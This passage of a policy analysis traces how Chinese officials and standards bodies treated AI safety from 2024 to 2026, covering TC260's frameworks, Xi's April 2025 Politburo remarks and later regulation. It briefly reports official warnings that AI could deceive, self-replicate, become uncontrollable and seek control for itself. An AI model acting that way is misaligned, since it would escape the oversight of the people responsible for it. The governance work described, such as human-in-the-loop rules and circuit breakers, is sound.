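Later evidence also counts against the bolder reading. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the 2026 World AI Conference says Xi's speech there was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. If that is right, The Economist credited Xi in 2024 with a fear he had not yet expressed in public. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of China's top seven officials, had been more direct than Xi at Davos in January 2025. Concordia AI reports that he compared AI safety measures to the brakes on a car and called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable danger with a high impact.

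*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that control and growth have competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017, and that the emphasis shifts in cycles with the leaders' view of China's economy and technological position. If so, the plenum clause reflects the priorities of mid-2024, and a bad year for the economy could weaken the clause's effect even if it were never repealed.

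### What officials did by early 2025

On 12 August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, became the first senior regulator to explain what the plenum meant for the internet, in a Xinhua interview summarised by Concordia AI. On AI, he wanted China to build its own large models and computing capacity, and to guide the use of AI in different industries. He also promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. He was probably not thinking of catastrophe, since his examples of misuse were leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property, which are the CAC's usual concerns. Because the interview was about governing cyberspace, he may have had the article on generative AI in mind as much as the one on public security.

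Four weeks later, on 9 September, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee close to the CAC, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) at a forum during the CAC's cybersecurity week. The framework is much nearer to The Economist's picture. According to Concordia AI, it sorts risks into two groups. The first covers risks inherent in the technology, which can come from models and algorithms, data or AI systems. The second covers risks from using AI, which can arise in cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking and ethics.

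The committee includes frontier risks in the framework, warning that people could misuse AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that AI could become uncontrollable in the future and seek control for itself. Ng considers the framework's treatment of such risks extensive. According to Concordia AI, few of the recommended technical measures are aimed at them, although the committee does call for research on explaining how AI systems work, for tracking and sharing information about safety incidents, and for international cooperation on standards. Companies did not have to follow any of this advice, because the framework is guidance and not a formal standard.

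TC260 presented the framework as part of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, not the Third Plenum clause. It had also raised these dangers before the plenum. In a February 2024 document, Ng notes, it told providers of generative AI to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but set no concrete tests for them. When the committee began turning that document into a national standard in May, the first draft left out the long-term risks. The plenum may have made it easier for the committee to publish a list of risks it had already drawn up.

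The binding rules still focused on content. Five days after the framework came out, the CAC published draft rules requiring visible and invisible labels on AI-generated material. Companies also continued to register public chatbots and image generators under rules from 2023, registering 238 systems in 2024. Concordia AI compares the process to licensing, because regulators get access to a model before release and both provincial and national offices must approve it. The tests cover discrimination, commercial violations and material that offends "core socialist values". Ng points out that regulators could use the same process for frontier risks, for example by making developers test whether a model helps people build biological weapons.

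Progress towards a general AI law was slow. The Economist reported that the law had quietly dropped off the government's agenda because ministries disagreed, whereas Concordia AI found that the State Council's May 2024 plan still listed it as "under preparation". In July an official in the national legislature indicated a preference for applying existing rules flexibly and passing smaller pieces of legislation.

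Sheehan had suggested watching for a national AI safety institute like those in Britain and the United States, which test advanced models, but China had none by early 2025. Shanghai had opened an AI safety and governance laboratory a week before the plenum, and Beijing's city government had set up a similar institute in September 2024 under Zeng Yi, one of the scientists most worried about extreme risks. Leading Chinese institutions launched a China AI Safety & Development Association at the AI summit in France in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

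TC260 again took the most specific step. In January 2025 it published a draft list of standards it might develop, including some on loss of control and on the use of AI in cyberattacks.

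## The April 2025 Politburo study session

When the Politburo held its second study session on AI, on 25 April 2025, Chinese AI companies were much stronger than at the Third Plenum nine months earlier. In January the start-up DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as the best American systems. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi soon afterwards, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). But American export controls still limited China's access to advanced chips, and the economy was weak. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half year on year in the first quarter. In the policy cycle that Singer and Sheehan describe, the leaders now had reasons both to tighten and to relax control over AI.

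Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had already warned plainly about AI at Davos in January, in reply to questions from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. Besides comparing safety measures to a car's brakes, Ding spoke of a "Pandora's box" of uncontrollable risks, China Daily (2025) reported. According to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025), he also said China was developing AI mainly to transform its economy and improve people's lives, and would avoid "excessive international competition". He wanted safety measures so that China could develop AI quickly, and he said China already had robust regulatory systems.

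Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI in the Party's theoretical journal ten days before the session. He called its development "explosive", accused advanced countries of blocking those trying to catch up, and asked for better risk assessment. *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, interprets his use of the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" as a hint of concern about loss of control. Officials had been repeating that phrase since 2017, so it is weak evidence of such concern.

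### One paragraph in six

Xinhua's headline on the study session gives Xi's priorities as self-reliance, a strong orientation toward applications, and orderly development. In CSET's translation, his remarks fill six paragraphs:

1. AI is a strategic technology. China has made a leap in strength but must "face disparities head-on" and improve its supervision of AI.
2. China needs breakthroughs in basic theory, advanced chips and foundational software, and should use AI to change how scientists do research.
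3. China has plentiful data, a huge industrial base and a large market. Companies should lead innovation, and the state should plan computing power and open up more data.
4. The government should help through taxes, procurement, finance and intellectual property rules, and schools should teach AI at every stage.
5. AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities.
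6. China should cooperate with other countries on AI, help the Global South build its capabilities, and push for common rules and standards.

In the fifth paragraph, about an eighth of the text, Xi asks officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards. He also wants systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". He doesn't name a danger, a responsible ministry or a date.

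Xi also gave risk two sentences in 2018, so only what he said about it changed. In its newsletter, Concordia AI finds no earlier case of the Chinese government calling AI's risks "unprecedented", and counts the three systems among the most specific safety measures in any high-level document on AI. The Chinese adjective, 前所未遇, literally means "never before encountered", so it can describe a new kind of risk as easily as an enormous one.

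### Where the three systems came from

In DigiChina's forum on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and in the revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025. The emergency plan is the more likely source because it appeared only two months before Xi spoke.

But Chinese officials use these terms for many kinds of danger. The National Security Commission did so in 2023, and the Third Plenum used them for biological threats. Xi may simply have been extending to AI what the state already does about epidemics, which would fit Sheehan's reading of the plenum clause.

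An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk saw a closer parallel in papers from the China AI Safety and Development Association, which had launched in Paris that February. One of the Association's more ambitious aims was to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Xi mentioned early warning, but not the thresholds or the catastrophic and existential risks that made the Association's proposal distinctive.

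The Association calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. According to Singer and colleagues, it mainly represents China abroad and does not appear to be set up to test models itself, though some of its members do test them. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

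Xue Lan connects several of these possible sources. He chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, helped build the Association and has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019, on emergency management. He could have carried the idea to the leadership, but there is no direct evidence that he did. Singer and colleagues think Xi's remarks suggest the Association's experts may be influencing him. They also think the government backed the Association mostly because it wanted a place in global discussions of AI.

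### How analysts read the session

In DigiChina's forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's words on risk his "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He thought the call for new laws and warning systems signalled "imminent regulatory action". Wagner and Zhou agreed that the language was new, but concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Standards bodies already had detailed work plans, and it was unclear whether the speech would make them work faster. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered frontier risks.

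Helen Toner of CSET was struck more by how little had changed. Xi did not mention large language models, reasoning models, AI agents or AGI, even though these had transformed the field since 2018. Her point is stronger because the Politburo had specifically mentioned general AI in April 2023. Two years later, with far more capable systems in use, Xi spoke only of AI. A leader mainly worried about the most powerful models would have good reason to mention them, though Party readouts are often this general.

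Other contributors focused more on the paragraphs about development. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the passage on chips as a response to American controls, which he thought Chinese leaders probably saw as an existential threat. He summed up their position as "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China wanted to win by using AI across the economy, not by racing to AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought Beijing would tacitly support AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

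Most of these readings are compatible. Singer is right that Xi had not spoken so strongly about AI risk before, and Triolo and Loke are right about what most of the text covered. The main disagreement is over whether the new wording would change what regulators did.

### The lecturer

Xi's choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, gives little support to the idea that the session was about frontier risks. Zheng, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition and has rarely discussed large models in public. Toner took his selection as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest systems. Zheng had also been a delegate to three Party congresses, which made him a politically safe choice.

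ChinaTalk's contributor was more hopeful, noting that Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and said that past technologies had sometimes caused "disasters for humanity". The contributor also cited Gao Wen's paper on AGI, though Gao wrote it after his 2018 lecture, and compared Xi's chosen experts to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two AI pioneers who warn of catastrophe. The comparison is too generous to Zheng, whose quoted remarks would fit almost any technology. He has also named giving machines self-awareness and emotions as one of AI's three great challenges, a goal many safety researchers would find worrying.

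### Whose public good?

Singer also saw the safety community's influence in Xi's closing paragraph, where he says AI can be an "international public good". Xue Lan was lead author of a July 2024 report that called AI safety a "global public good", and a group of Chinese and Western scientists later repeated the idea in a statement from Venice. Singer thought Xi had borrowed the term directly.

Xi may have picked up the phrase from Xue, but ChinaTalk's contributor points out two differences. Xi said "international" (国际), and only Xinhua's English version changed this to "global" (全球). More importantly, the scientists were calling AI safety a public good, arguing that every country gains when one prevents a disaster. Xi was calling AI itself a public good and offering the technology to developing countries.

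### Did regulation follow?

More regulation did follow, though the binding rules had little to do with frontier risks.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules, in force from September 2025 | AI service providers | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Nobody | Yes, in some detail |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force from January 2026 | Mainly the state, in its article on AI | None by name |
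| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Government bodies, as guidance | None in the Party's proposals on AI governance |
| National AI law | Nobody, as there was no law by late 2025 | Only in scholars' proposals |

The labelling rules can't count as a result of the session, because regulators had adopted them in March 2025.

Framework 2.0 comes closest to what Singer expected. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, both under the CAC, released it a year after the first version. *How China Views AI Risks and What to Do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a much fuller treatment of catastrophic risks. The drafters warn that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advise developers to keep such material out of training data. To prevent loss of control, they want people to make the final decisions at critical stages, and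 recommend "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also warn that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones, but propose only better assessment of security flaws in response.

None of this is binding, but it could become so. TC260 issued a list of planned standards within four months of the first framework, and some of its labelling standards were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. However, Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the priority among the framework's nearly thirty risks.

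The national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article on AI. The law is binding, but the new article mostly lists what the state will support, including research, computing power and training data. It also commits the state to better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety/security supervision, but doesn't specify which tests a company should run on a dangerous model.

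DigiChina describes the 15th Five-Year Plan as a central guide to Chinese policy through 2030. In its proposals for the plan, adopted in October 2025, the Central Committee called for better laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards on AI, the same four items Xi had listed in April, in the same order. The Committee clearly drew on his remarks, but its passage on AI governance left out his three systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

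A national AI law was still under consideration at the end of 2025 but was not urgent, according to a later issue of *AI Safety in China*. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wanted the State Council to have the power to suspend work on AI systems that threaten human survival. His team's model law, updated a month before the study session, included licences for high-risk uses and protection for whistleblowers. But Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagreed on whether the country needed a comprehensive law.

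Official experts were also divided on how urgent frontier risks were. In November 2025 a think tank under the industry ministry rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon, though it would be very severe. The think tank was more worried about cyberattacks. In its tests of 15 open-source Chinese coding models, non-experts got working attack code in about a third of attempts.

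Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that by July 2026 China had the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations. He lists mandatory registration and testing, labelling, strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards for AI agents. Singer's forecast was therefore right about regulation in general, but fifteen months after the session the clearest official treatment of frontier risks was still voluntary guidance.

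### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he stressed that AI must always be under human control. The phrase was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative he announced in 2023, but now he used it in his own speech. In the same passage he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma and Liu, 2026) interpreted this as criticism of the growing treatment of AI as a security matter, at a time of export controls and corporate blacklists.

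Much of the speech was about sharing AI. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Euronews (2026) reported that the organization's members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

Observers disagreed about the speech, much as they had about the study session. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Triolo called Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and described a growing network of Chinese institutes able to test advanced models. In the same collection, Loke noted that Xi had distinguished risks "internal" to AI systems from "external" ones, which resembles the Western distinction between loss of control and misuse. Alvin Wang Graylin left the conference with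 a different impression. People close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information, and he found loss of control largely absent from AI companies' priorities. His sources are anonymous, but their account matches the binding rules better than Triolo's does.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that these attacks were mostly about how Amodei had treated China, since he had described the Party as an authoritarian rival and asked for tighter chip controls. They found that Chinese technical and policy experts doubted his motives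 and the feasibility of a slowdown, but did not reject the idea outright. Some influential figures told them in conversation that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in a slowdown as one response.

In public, at least one prominent adviser was less open to the idea. Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulators to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Gao sits on the state's AI advisory committee, but he was speaking as an expert, not for the Politburo. Although he opposes a slowdown, his 2021 paper on AGI suggests he doesn't think the danger is imaginary.
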